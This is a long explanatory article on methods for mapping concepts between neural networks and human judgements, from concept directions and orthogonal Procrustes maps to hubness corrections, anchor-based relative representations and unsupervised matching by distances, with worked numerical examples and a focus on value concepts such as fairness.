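# Mapping concepts between neural networks and humans with cross-space alignment methods

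## What does it mean to find the human counterpart of a model's concept?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers slightly, over and over, until the program does well on examples. The network turns each input, such as a word, a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers called a vector, and works on that. Two networks trained separately represent the same word with different vectors. Researchers have several methods for relating the two sets of vectors, and they usually call this work representational alignment. The name is confusing, because in AI safety "alignment" means getting AI systems to do what people want. "Map" is a clearer word for a function that converts vectors from one network's space into vectors in another's.

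Psychologists can turn people's judgements into vectors too, so it may be possible to find the human counterpart of a model's concept. The counterpart is the human concept that plays the same part in human judgement as the model's concept plays in the model. Finding it is mostly a curiosity for a concept like dog, but matters more for value concepts, such as fairness, which concern what is good, important or forbidden.

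### From text to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Each layer in a stack then computes a correction from the surrounding tokens and adds it to a running total, called the residual stream. By the middle of the stack, "bank" has different vectors in sentences about rivers and loans. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers at any stage are the model's activity, or activations. An embedding is the vector that stands for one word, text, image or concept, and these vectors lie in the representation space. This space has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70m, a small research model, and 8,192 in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

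Nobody instructs the network to put similar things near each other. The arrangement comes out of the training task, predicting the next token, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, worked out why. Their toy data consists of sentences on the pattern "The organism that grows roots is...", with plants and animals to fill the blank. Make a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Put a 1 where the word ever follows the context and a 0 elsewhere, then subtract each column's average. "Apple" and "tulip" fill many of the same blanks, so their rows look alike. In an idealised version of training, the matrix of word embeddings settles (up to its overall size) into the form

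$$W = U\,\Sigma^{1/2} R,$$

where U and Σ come from splitting that table into its main patterns, strongest first, and R is in effect an arbitrary rotation. Words with similar rows get similar vectors. In the toy data the strongest pattern separates plants from animals and the next one separates mammals from other animals.

The derivation assumes that a model has at least as many dimensions as there are words, but large language models have fewer. Still, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) found that patterns in how words occur together also shape the geometry of representations in deep transformers, the design behind current language models.

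Nearness is a rough guide, though. It is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared several ways of building a vector for the same sentence in RoBERTa, an older language model. These vectors were close together by that measure but performed very differently on linguistic tests. According to *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), what distance in the space means is still an open question.

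The difficulty of comparing networks starts with R, the rotation in the formula. Training determines how the vectors are arranged relative to one another, but not how the whole arrangement is rotated. Suppose network A has dog at (2, 1) and cat at (2, 2), and network B has the same arrangement after a quarter-turn, with dog at (−1, 2) and cat at (−2, 2). The distance from dog to cat is 1 in both networks, but A's dog vector is at a right angle to B's, so their cosine similarity is 0, as if the two concepts were unrelated. *ARO* (2026) explains that transformers have this same freedom, since applying one rotation consistently to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream leaves the model computing exactly the same function.

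McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured how much nine copies of Pythia-70m differed after training from different random starts. The rotations between them were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. He also trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's activity as a few active features out of many, on one copy and applied it to the others. In all but the earliest layers, it reconstructed their activity worse than always predicting the average would have. After he fitted a single rotation for each pair, the SAE recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. These models are tiny by current standards, and McCann says the test still needs to be repeated on models with more than ten billion parameters.

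The axes can still be meaningful inside one network. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes an image classifier that lost much of its accuracy when the experimenters rotated an early layer and retrained the layers above it. Its individual neurons mattered, even though they didn't line up with the neurons of another network. The pattern of relations does carry over between networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that distances between examples are similar in networks trained from different random starts, and a map is conceivable only because of this regularity.

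### Concept directions

A concept direction is a direction in the representation space along which activity rises when a given concept is present. There are several ways to find one, and the simplest is difference in means. Collect texts with the concept and texts without it, average the model's activity over each group, and subtract:

$$u = \text{mean activity with the concept} - \text{mean activity without it}.$$

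Suppose the activity were only three numbers. Two texts about fairness give (4, 1, 5) and (2, 1, 3), which average to (3, 1, 4). Two texts about other things give (0, 1, 4) and (2, 1, 2), which average to (1, 1, 3). The fairness direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0, 1). A new text's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the fairness direction. A text at (3, 5, 2) scores 6 + 0 + 2 = 8, and one at (1, 5, 2) scores 4.

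Suppose the third number has nothing to do with fairness but grows with the length of the text, and the fairness texts happened to be longer. A very long article about gardening, at (1, 1, 15), scores 17, higher than any of the fairness texts. The method picks out the concept only if everything else is about the same on average in both groups, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states. This condition often fails in practice. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing among the ways the two groups tend to differ.

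The best-studied case is truth. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), subtracted the average activity on false statements from the average on true ones. The resulting direction sorted statements about as accurately as a trained classifier did, and it had more influence on the model's outputs. Adding it while the model processed a false statement pushed the answer towards TRUE. *MURANO* (2026) reproduced the size of these effects to within 0.03. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examined the same kind of direction layer by layer and found that in early layers it mostly captured a direction that sorts affirmative sentences correctly but gets negated ones ("Paris is not in France") backwards. At layer 7 that direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, compared with roughly 0.1 for a general direction that sorts both kinds of sentence correctly.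 A researcher who tested only affirmative sentences at that layer would have labelled the first direction "truth". By the middle layers, the general direction was dominant.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 1,200 short stories per emotion. To reduce contamination, they subtracted the average over all the emotions, then removed the main patterns of variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. They still expect some contamination to remain.

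### Why anyone wants a counterpart

Finding the human counterpart of a model's concept has two uses. The first is to identify what a model is aiming at. Researchers who found the vector a model uses to rank its options would have a few thousand numbers and no idea what kind of option ranks highly. A human counterpart would give them a name for it. The second use is to specify an aim. People could point to the model's own concept instead of relying on a description in words. *Translating between Latent Spaces*, a 2022 project from the SERI MATS research programme, calls the ability to find human concepts in a network and change them at will the gold standard of interpretability.

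The project also gives a definition of what it would take, in a toy world of ten cells with circles moving across them. One model of this world stores the direction in which the blue circles move as a single number. A second model stores the contents of every cell, so that the same fact lies scattered across its state. Write f₁ and f₂ for the functions that turn an observation into each model's internal state, and c for the function that reads the concept off the first model's state. The concept as it exists in the second model is then

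$$g(z) = c\big(f_1(f_2^{-1}(z))\big).$$

To apply the formula, we start with a state of the second model, work out which observation would have produced it, present that observation to the first model, and read off the concept. This requires that each state come from only one observation, so the second model must preserve all the information in its observations. Human minds discard a great deal of it, so for people the formula is more an ideal than a usable procedure.

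A direction probably has to match a concept more closely to specify a system's aim than to read the concept from a network. When the project's members looked for "shoe height" in a network trained on pictures of clothing, the direction they found in the larger network also made the shoes brighter. That direction might measure height well enough on ordinary shoes, but it would be a worse target, since a system that pushed hard along it would increase brightness as well as height.

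### Scoring, mapping and testing

Work on relating two spaces does several different jobs, and it is easy to take success at one for success at another. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, separate measuring how similar two systems' representations are from bridging them, that is, bringing them into a shared space. (They add a further aim, retraining one system to resemble the other, which changes a model's concepts and doesn't translate them.)

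Scoring gives one number for a whole pair of spaces. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, fitted the spaces of 77 models to a space built from human similarity judgements and reported how much of the human variance each fit explained. Each fit involved a map between the spaces, but they used it only to compute the score. Two spaces can score high overall and still match badly on the concept somebody cares about.

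A learned map takes any vector from one space and returns a vector in the other. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) learned maps between unlabelled models and a space whose features already had descriptions, then looked up concepts such as chess. However, a map returns a vector even when the original direction has no equivalent in the other space, and nothing about that vector shows that the match failed.

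We therefore need to test whether the mapped vector has the same function as the original. Between two models, the natural test is steering, which means adding the vector to the second model's activity and watching its behaviour. When Puri and colleagues did this, the generated text moved towards the chosen concepts. Other results have been less consistent. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred vectors that make a model reply in a particular language, and they worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between.

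A high matching score does not guarantee success in a direct test. In McCann's models, at least 99 per cent of SAE features in the intermediate layers had a match in the other copy by the customary measure, but the same SAEs failed when he ran them on the other copy's activity without a rotation. Testing a match with a person is harder still, because nobody can add a vector to a person's thinking and see what happens.

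### Representing a value and holding it

A model has to represent cruelty to write a convincing villain, and unfairness to summarise a court case in which a party complains of it. A model represents a value when its internal activity tracks that value, and holds the value when that activity also governs the model's own choices, including when nobody has raised the subject. Applying difference in means to texts about fairness provides evidence only that the model represents fairness.

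The emotion study is a good illustration, even though emotions aren't values. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the passage, whoever has it, and do not on their own track any one character's state over time. That includes the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversation. Still, the vectors affected the model's choices between pairs of activities, which the team converted into a ranking score. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.71). Artificially adding that vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

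The two findings support each other. Steering alone would show that a direction can change a model's choices, but not that those choices normally depend on it. Even a perfect translation of a model's fairness concept into the human one would not show whether the model is fair.

### What makes two concepts match

All of this assumes that two concepts can match. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, describe two accounts of where a concept's meaning comes from. On the "external grounding" account, the concept Dog gets its meaning from a causal link to real dogs. On the "conceptual web" account, Dog gets its meaning from its relations to Cat, Domesticated and Loyal, which in turn depend on other concepts, including Dog. In an example they take from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, "mutton" doesn't cover the living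 animal because "sheep" does, and if English had no word "mutton", neighbouring words would take on its meaning.

There are two standing objections to the view that a concept's meaning depends on its place in a web of other concepts. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every symbol leads only to more symbols. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that if meaning depends on the whole web, any difference between two people's webs changes the meaning, so no two people share a concept. In Goldstone and Rogosky's example, John believes that mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows about spores, but it would be odd to conclude that they can't both be thinking of mushrooms.

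Fodor also rejected the obvious reply that the two concepts need only be similar. Similarity presumably depends on how many beliefs the two people share. If the shared beliefs are literally the same, the account still relies on identity, and if they are only similar, it assumes the notion of similarity it was supposed to explain.

Goldstone and Rogosky propose that two concepts correspond if they play equivalent roles in their systems. The concepts need not be identical, so Joan's and John's can correspond even if the two disagree about spores. Similarity alone is not enough, though. John's concept of an alligator is a lot like Joan's concept of a crocodile, but his concept of a crocodile corresponds to hers because its role is closer. Their matching program, ABSURDIST, can find correspondences using only the distances between concepts within each system, so they don't need to count shared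 beliefs. It did better when it also had some outside hints.

A human counterpart, defined by the part a concept plays in judgement, is a correspondence in this sense. Goldstone and Rogosky count any information from outside the conceptual web as external grounding, including labels and a teacher's hints. By that standard, matched examples, which are pairs of vectors already known to stand for the same thing, are also external grounding. Methods that don't need such pairs rely only on the conceptual web.

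There is little outside evidence to help match value concepts. Anyone can check a dog concept against dogs, but for fairness people have only verdicts on particular cases, and they disagree about those. Matching value concepts therefore depends more on their relations to other concepts, and relations can mislead. Goldstone and Rogosky recall the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment of a twin earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, so people there who say "water" mean something else. Similarly, a model might have a concept that stands in all the usual relations to desert, equality and cheating, but whose activity tracks what people would call fair rather than what is fair. The two coincide in most text, and a comparison of relations would pair the concept with human fairness. But they differ when a procedure is rigged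 and nobody has noticed, because people would still call it fair.

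## How is a map between two spaces learned from matched examples?

A map learned from a small dictionary can translate words that the dictionary leaves out. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word embeddings on English text and, separately, on Spanish text. When they plotted the vectors for the numbers one to five, the points had a similar arrangement in both languages, and so did the points for a few animals. (They turned the plots by hand to make the likeness easier to see.) They then took the 5,000 most frequent English words, got Spanish translations from Google Translate, and fitted a matrix $W$ that carries each English vector as close as possible to the vector of its translation. If $x_i$ is an English vector and $y_i$ is its Spanish partner, the best $W$ minimises the sum of squared misses:

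$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

This is least squares, the method used to fit a straight line to a scatter of points. A matrix can rotate, stretch or flatten a space, but can't bend it. The team translated a word from outside the dictionary by multiplying its vector by $W$ and picking the Spanish word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result.

In a test on the next 1,000 English words, the map's first choice was correct for 33 per cent, and the right word was among its first five choices for 51 per cent. Picking the Spanish word with the closest spelling was correct for 13 per cent, or 24 per cent with five choices. With embeddings trained on billions of words of news, the map's scores rose to 53 and 75 per cent. The true figures are probably higher, since synonyms counted as mistakes.

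The number of pairs needed to learn a map depends on the number of dimensions. If each word is represented by two numbers, two pairs determine $W$, so knowing the Spanish for "one" and "four" would be enough to translate the other number words. Mikolov and colleagues got their best English-to-Spanish results with English vectors of 800 numbers and Spanish vectors of 200, so $W$ has 160,000 entries. Each pair supplies 200 equations, so any dictionary with fewer than 800 pairs leaves part of $W$ undetermined.

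A map returns a vector even for a word with no good translation, but if that vector is far from every real word in the target language, the translation may be poor. Mikolov and colleagues kept only the words whose mapped vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with some Spanish word. This left 54 per cent of the test set, and the right answer was among the first five for 90 per cent of those words.

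### Keeping the map rigid

If two spaces differ only by an arbitrary rotation, as McCann found for copies of one small language model, then a map that can also stretch the space has more freedom than it needs. In *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) compare the task to taking two maps of England drawn without a compass and turning one until the major cities line up.

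A matrix that only rotates or reflects is orthogonal, which means that $W^\top W = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix that leaves every vector alone. For any two vectors $x$ and $z$,

$$(Wx)\cdot(Wz) = x^\top W^\top W z = x\cdot z .$$

Lengths, distances and angles all follow from dot products, so an orthogonal map keeps every one of them.

Smith and colleagues argue that a consistent map has to be orthogonal, because a single table of similarities between English and Italian words should serve for translation in both directions. If $W$ maps English into Italian, using the same table in reverse means that $W^\top$ maps Italian back into English. A word mapped into Italian and back should return to where it started, so $W^\top W$ has to be the identity. The weak point is the requirement of a single table, since many maps that stretch the space also have an exact inverse that returns every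 word to its starting point, but that inverse isn't $W^\top$. The argument therefore supports using an orthogonal map when one table must serve both directions, but it doesn't show that the English and Italian spaces really differ by a rotation.

Finding the best orthogonal map is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. (Procrustes was the bandit of Greek myth who stretched or trimmed his guests to fit a bed, though the orthogonal version rules out stretching.) Put the matched vectors side by side as the columns of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, so that column $i$ of each stands for the same thing. The task is to minimise $\lVert WX-Y\rVert^2$, the sum of all the squared misses, over orthogonal $W$. Multiplying out gives

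$$\lVert WX-Y\rVert^2=\lVert WX\rVert^2+\lVert Y\rVert^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top YX^\top),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Since $W$ keeps lengths, $\lVert WX\rVert^2$ equals $\lVert X\rVert^2$ whatever rotation we choose. Only the last term depends on $W$, and we want that trace to be as large as possible.

The singular value decomposition writes any square matrix as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation or reflection. Here it gives $YX^\top=USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ has non-negative numbers $s_i$, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substitute this into the trace and move $V^\top$ to the front, which leaves a trace unchanged:

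$$\mathrm{tr}(W^\top USV^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(ZS)=\sum_i s_i z_{ii},\qquad Z=V^\top W^\top U .$$

$Z$ is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when every $z_{ii}$ equals 1, which makes $Z$ the identity and gives

$$W=UV^\top .$$

Peter Schönemann published this solution in 1966. It takes one decomposition of a matrix no larger than the embedding dimension, with no training.

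### A worked example

Suppose three matched examples link network A to network B: (1, 0) matches (0, 1), (0, 1) matches (−1, 0), and (1, 1) matches (−1, 1). Then

$$YX^\top=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=UV^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 3 and 1, and $W$ is a 90-degree rotation. It maps all three points exactly onto their partners, so the residual, the total squared error, is 0. It also works on new points. In the earlier example of two networks that differ by a quarter-turn, $W$ maps dog from (2, 1) in A to (−1, 2), its exact position in B.

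Now suppose the dictionary contains an error and matches (1, 1) to (1, 1). The best orthogonal map becomes a rotation by 45 degrees, and the residual rises to 2.34. The wrong pair also makes the other two miss by 0.77 each. An unconstrained least-squares map fits the same three pairs better, with a residual of 1.33, but it does so by distorting the space. Dog and cat are a distance of 1 apart in network A, and the unconstrained map shrinks that distance to a third. The rotation puts them in the wrong place but keeps them 1 apart. It also puts them nearer their true positions than the unconstrained map does, despite its larger residual.

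A few errors matter much less when there are thousands of pairs, and the orthogonal and unconstrained maps then differ mainly when the whole dictionary is poor. Smith and colleagues built a "pseudo-dictionary" from strings that English and Italian share, such as "London", "DNA" and "tortilla". An unconstrained map fitted to these pairs translated 1 per cent of test words correctly from English to Italian and 3 per cent from Italian to English. Their orthogonal method scored 40 and 34 per cent, but it also used a better way of looking up the answer, so orthogonality doesn't explain the whole improvement. With a proper dictionary and the same simple look-up for both, the gap was much smaller, with the orthogonal map scoring 37 per cent from English to Italian and the unconstrained map 34 per cent.

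### When rigidity helps and when it hurts

*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proves that a rotation can align two spaces closely if their dot products roughly agree. Suppose the squared difference between the two spaces' dot products averages at most $\delta^2$ over all pairs of items. After the Procrustes rotation, the average squared distance between matched vectors is at most $\sqrt{2D}\,\delta$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. For vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is 0.39, which means an average cosine similarity of at least 0.80. No better general guarantee is possible, though the real models the team measured did far better than the worst case. The guarantee does not extend to concepts outside the set used to fit the rotation.

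The same team then searched documents embedded by one text model with queries embedded by another, using seven models. Where the dimensions differed, they padded the shorter vectors with zeros. The search failed almost completely without a map but worked with an orthogonal map fitted on 10,000 documents, and fitting on more documents added little. The orthogonal map beat the unconstrained one most clearly when the queries came from the stronger model, but the unconstrained map could do better when they came from the weaker model. Maystre and colleagues suggest that the orthogonal map preserves useful structure in the stronger model that an unconstrained map would lose.

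That loss could be serious for value concepts. Suppose a model separates fairness from equality along some direction, and the fit shrinks that direction because the matched examples hardly vary along it. The two concepts would then map to nearly the same point in the human space, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't distinguish them.

However, a rotation can't correct for real differences in how two spaces are arranged. In *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning*, Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019) fitted orthogonal maps on 8,000 word pairs, then added an unconstrained step that moved each word towards the midpoint between it and its translation. On embeddings trained on web text, the added step raised the share of English words with a correct translation in the top five from 60.6 to 61.6 per cent for Spanish,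 which is closer to English and left little to correct, and from 31.7 to 40.0 per cent for Russian.

The text used to train the embeddings mattered even more than the map. Using the same 8,000 pairs and the same orthogonal method, Doval and colleagues got 66 per cent for Spanish with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and 17 per cent with embeddings trained on Twitter. For Finnish, the figures were 45 per cent and below 1 per cent. The Twitter collections were smaller as well as noisier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the style of the text, but it shows that a large dictionary can't make up for badly matched spaces.

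### Looking up the answer

The mapped vector almost never lands exactly on a word, so someone has to choose which word it stands for. The obvious choice is the nearest neighbour, but in spaces with many dimensions a few points, known as hubs, are near neighbours of many others. Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, found that mapping makes this worse. They listed the 20 nearest Italian words for each of 1,500 test items. No word appeared in more than 11 lists when they started from the true Italian vectors, but the biggest hubs appeared in 40 or more when they started from English vectors mapped into Italian. Many hubs were junk. For example, the nearest neighbour of "backwardness" was the string "11/09/2002" instead of the correct translation, "arretratezza". The same string was among the 20 nearest neighbours of over a hundred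 other English words.

Dinu and colleagues dealt with this by reversing the question: they looked for the Italian word that ranked "backwardness" highest among all the mapped English words. A hub is close to so many words that it ranks most of them low. This raised accuracy from 30 to 38 per cent with 5,000 training pairs. The correction that later work adopted is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), from Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*. For a mapped source vector $Wx$ and a candidate $y$, the score is

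$$\mathrm{CSLS}(Wx,y)=2\cos(Wx,y)-r_T(Wx)-r_S(y).$$

Here $r_T(Wx)$ is the average cosine similarity between $Wx$ and its K nearest target words, and $r_S(y)$ is the same average for $y$ and its K nearest mapped source words. Conneau and colleagues set K to 10. A hub is close to many source words, so its $r_S$ is high, which lowers its score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "backwardness" has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the hub and 0.55 with the correct word, "arretratezza". The hub's $r_S$ is 0.58 and the correct word's is 0.40, while $r_T$ is 0.50 for both because it depends only on "backwardness". The hub scores 1.20 − 0.50 − 0.58 = 0.12, and the correct word scores 1.10 − 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the correct word ranks higher. The $r_T$ term never changes the ranking of candidates for a single source word, but it matters when the search runs in the other direction or when someone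 compares scores across source words to decide which matches to trust.

With maps fitted by Procrustes on 5,000 English words, CSLS raised accuracy from 77.4 to 81.4 per cent for English to Spanish and from 22.1 to 29.3 per cent for English to Esperanto. As in the work of Doval and colleagues, changing the training text made a bigger difference. When Conneau and colleagues switched from embeddings trained on web text to ones trained on Wikipedia, accuracy for English to Italian rose from 44.9 to 63.7 per cent. They attribute most of this gain to the text, and suspect that words occur together in similar ways in Wikipedia's different language editions.

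Joulin, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Loss in Translation*, pointed out that this procedure trains the map with least squares but then evaluates it with CSLS, a different criterion. They instead trained the map directly on a criterion modelled on CSLS. With that objective, a non-orthogonal map did better than an orthogonal one, and the largest improvements were for distant language pairs such as English and Chinese.

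Hubs also occur outside translation. *SATTC* (2026) matches electrical brain activity, recorded at the scalp, to the images people were viewing. A few kinds of image were near neighbours of many different recordings. Ordinary CSLS uses the same K everywhere, which suits evenly spread points. These recordings are crowded in some regions and sparse in others, so SATTC adapts K to the local density. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) tested CSLS on CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space, after pushing the image and text vectors too far towards each other. CSLS roughly halved the resulting loss of accuracy, leaving a loss of 7.4 percentage points.

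A researcher matching a model's directions to human concepts should therefore check how often each concept comes up as the nearest match. If "good" were the nearest concept to fifty different directions, it would be a poor translation of most of them.

### Describing points by their similarities to anchors

There is a way to compare spaces without fitting a map at all. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a set of items, called anchors, that both networks can process. They then replace each vector $x$ with the list of its cosine similarities to the anchor vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$:

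$$r(x)=\big(\cos(x,a_1),\ \cos(x,a_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(x,a_m)\big).$$

The first two matched examples above can serve as anchors. In network A they are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and dog, at (2, 1), has similarities of 0.89 and 0.45 to them. In network B the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and dog, at (−1, 2), has the same similarities to them. The two descriptions match without anyone working out the rotation. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a space doesn't change these similarities, but shifting it does.

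The team tried this on two sets of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different text. They compared about 20,000 shared words using 300 random anchors. The average cosine similarity between the same word's two vectors was about 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in the relative description. The nearest match to a word in the other space was nearly always the word itself. But of all the words listed among its ten nearest neighbours in either space, only 34 to 39 per cent were on both lists. This matters if a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts, because the point for "justice" can be matched correctly between two spaces even when the concepts around it differ.

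Random anchors carry redundant information when several of them are alike, and cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*. Their anchors are weighted averages of many matched examples, with weights learned in training. Their similarity measure first subtracts the average vector and evens out the spread in every direction, so shifting or stretching a space has little effect. To test the method, they trained a classifier to tell positive from negative product reviews in German, then ran it unchanged on a French model's representations of French reviews. It scored 67 out of 100 with random anchors and cosine similarity, compared with about 50 expected from guessing. With the new anchors and measure it scored 92, close to the 94 scored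 by a classifier trained directly on the French model.

*Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) instead measures distance along the curved surface on which the data lie. Using a few anchors, this distance recovered the matches among 10,000 images between pairs of small image networks better than cosine similarities or a fitted linear or orthogonal map.

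Maiorca (2026) notes in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* that relative descriptions aren't in either network's own coordinates, so a network's later layers can't use them as they are. A researcher could use them to compare a model's concept of fairness with people's, but steering the model with the human concept would still require a map back into the model's space.

### Where the matched examples come from

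Anchors are matched examples too, and every method so far needs someone to supply them. Mikolov and colleagues used Google Translate. Smith and colleagues paired words with the same spelling, assuming they had the same meaning. According to Maiorca, two items correspond when someone recognises that they refer to the same or similar concepts. Even when all the pairs are correct, the choice of pairs determines what the map does. Pairing photographs of cats with the word "cat" produces a map for searching images, while pairing photographs of houses with Van Gogh-style paintings of the same houses produces a map that changes the style.

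Objects are easy to match between a person and a model because an experimenter can show both the same photograph of, say, a dog. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) points out that the usual comparison of the two assumes that each object on one side matches the same object on the other. The equivalent for values would be to give both the same case, such as a manager who promotes her nephew over a better-qualified colleague. But the same input doesn't guarantee the same concept, since people may be judging the unfairness while the model's activity mostly reflects that the text is about families and offices.

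If a researcher pairs a model's "fairness" direction with human fairness because the labels agree, the learned map will carry one to the other. This isn't evidence that the two concepts match, because the researcher assumed the match when choosing the pair.

A more promising plan is to fit the map on concepts that nobody disputes, such as animals, tools and numbers, and then use it to translate a value concept, as one would a word missing from the dictionary. Mikolov and colleagues found that their map could sometimes translate words quite unrelated to those in the dictionary. But undisputed pairs may provide little information about the directions along which values vary, and the singular values from the Procrustes fit can help reveal this problem. A small singular value means that the matched examples barely constrain the map in that direction, and a zero means that the rotation there is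 arbitrary. Smith and colleagues gained a little accuracy by discarding the weakest directions. If a value concept lay mostly along those directions, its translation would be close to a guess, even if the map translated undisputed concepts well.

Fixing this would require more matched examples about values, but to create them, someone must already know which model concepts match which human ones. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) compares how people and language models judge colours without using known matches. It infers the matches using only the similarities between colours within each group's judgements.

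## Can a map be found without any matched examples?

Matching colours without known pairs is possible because a concept's distances to other concepts can be enough to identify it. Suppose that in one system the distance from dog to wolf is 2, from dog to car 5 and from wolf to car 6. A second system has three unlabelled points, x, y and z. The distance from x to y is 2, from x to z 5 and from y to z 6. Only x has distances of 2 and 5, so x must be dog, which makes y wolf and z car.

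This works only if the distances between concepts agree closely across the two systems and each concept has a pattern of distances that no other concept shares.

### Matching concepts by their distances

Goldstone and Rogosky automated this reasoning in ABSURDIST. The program receives a table of distances for each system and keeps a score $C(q,x)$ for every possible pair, where $q$ is a concept in the first system and $x$ is one in the second. The scores start near 0.5 and move towards 1 (a match) or 0 (no match). At each step, the program computes a net input for every pair:

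$$N(q,x)=\alpha E(q,x)+\beta R(q,x)-\chi I(q,x).$$

$E$ is outside evidence, such as a shared label, and setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves only the distances. $R$ is the support that a pair gets from the rest of the two systems:

$$R(q,x)=\frac{1}{\min(m,n)-1}\sum_{r\neq q}\sum_{y\neq x}e^{-|D(q,r)-D(x,y)|}\,C(r,y),$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of concepts and $D$ is distance. The exponential equals 1 when $q$ is as far from $r$ as $x$ is from $y$, and it shrinks as those distances diverge. Multiplying by $C(r,y)$ gives an agreement more weight if $r$ and $y$ already look like a match. $I$ is the average score of the rival pairs, which match $q$ or $x$ to something else. A positive net input raises the score by $N(1-C)$, and a negative one changes it by $NC$, so the score stays between 0 and 1.

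In the example of dog, wolf and car, if every score starts at exactly 0.5 and the weights are Goldstone and Rogosky's ($\beta=0.4$ and $\chi=0.6$), the support is 0.52 for matching dog to x and 0.36 for matching it to y. The competition is 0.5 for every pair, so both net inputs are negative and the scores fall to 0.455 and 0.422. The scores of the wrong pairs keep falling faster than those of the correct pairs. This weakens the competition against the correct pairs, and after a few steps the correct pairs' scores start to rise.

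To test ABSURDIST, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a plane and made a second system by copying them with a little noise. With 0.3 per cent noise, the program matched every concept correctly less than half the time when there were three concepts, 74 per cent of the time when there were five, and 92 per cent when there were fifteen. Fifteen concepts allow 1.3 trillion possible matchings, but each concept also has fourteen distances to identify it. The advantage of having more concepts disappeared at 0.6 per cent noise, when the program fully matched fifteen concepts in 17 per cent of runs and three concepts in 23 per cent. Random guessing would fully match three concepts 17 per cent of the time. Two people's concepts surely differ by more than this amount of noise, though people also have far more than fifteen concepts.

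ABSURDIST can also leave a concept unmatched. In one simulation, Joan and John had three concepts in common, but only Joan had a concept of truffle and only John had one of morel. The program matched the three shared concepts and left truffle and morel unmatched.

### Text, images and sounds

ABSURDIST's second system was a copy of the first. But in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) examined whether systems built from different kinds of data agree well enough to be mapped without matched examples. They used word embeddings trained on web text and made similar embeddings from about 9 million labelled photographs and 2 million labelled sound clips. In the photograph embeddings, two concepts were similar if they tended to appear with the same other things. They reasoned that rabbits, foxes and grass should have similar relations in pictures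 and in text, because both reflect the same world.

A matching between two systems puts their concepts in the same order, so we can compare the two tables of similarities entry by entry. Roads and Love scored each matching by the rank correlation between the tables. They then sampled up to 10,000 matchings at every level of accuracy, from entirely wrong to nearly right, and found that more accurate matchings scored higher. The correlation between accuracy and score was 0.99 for matchings between text and images, and 0.92 for matchings between sounds and either text or images.

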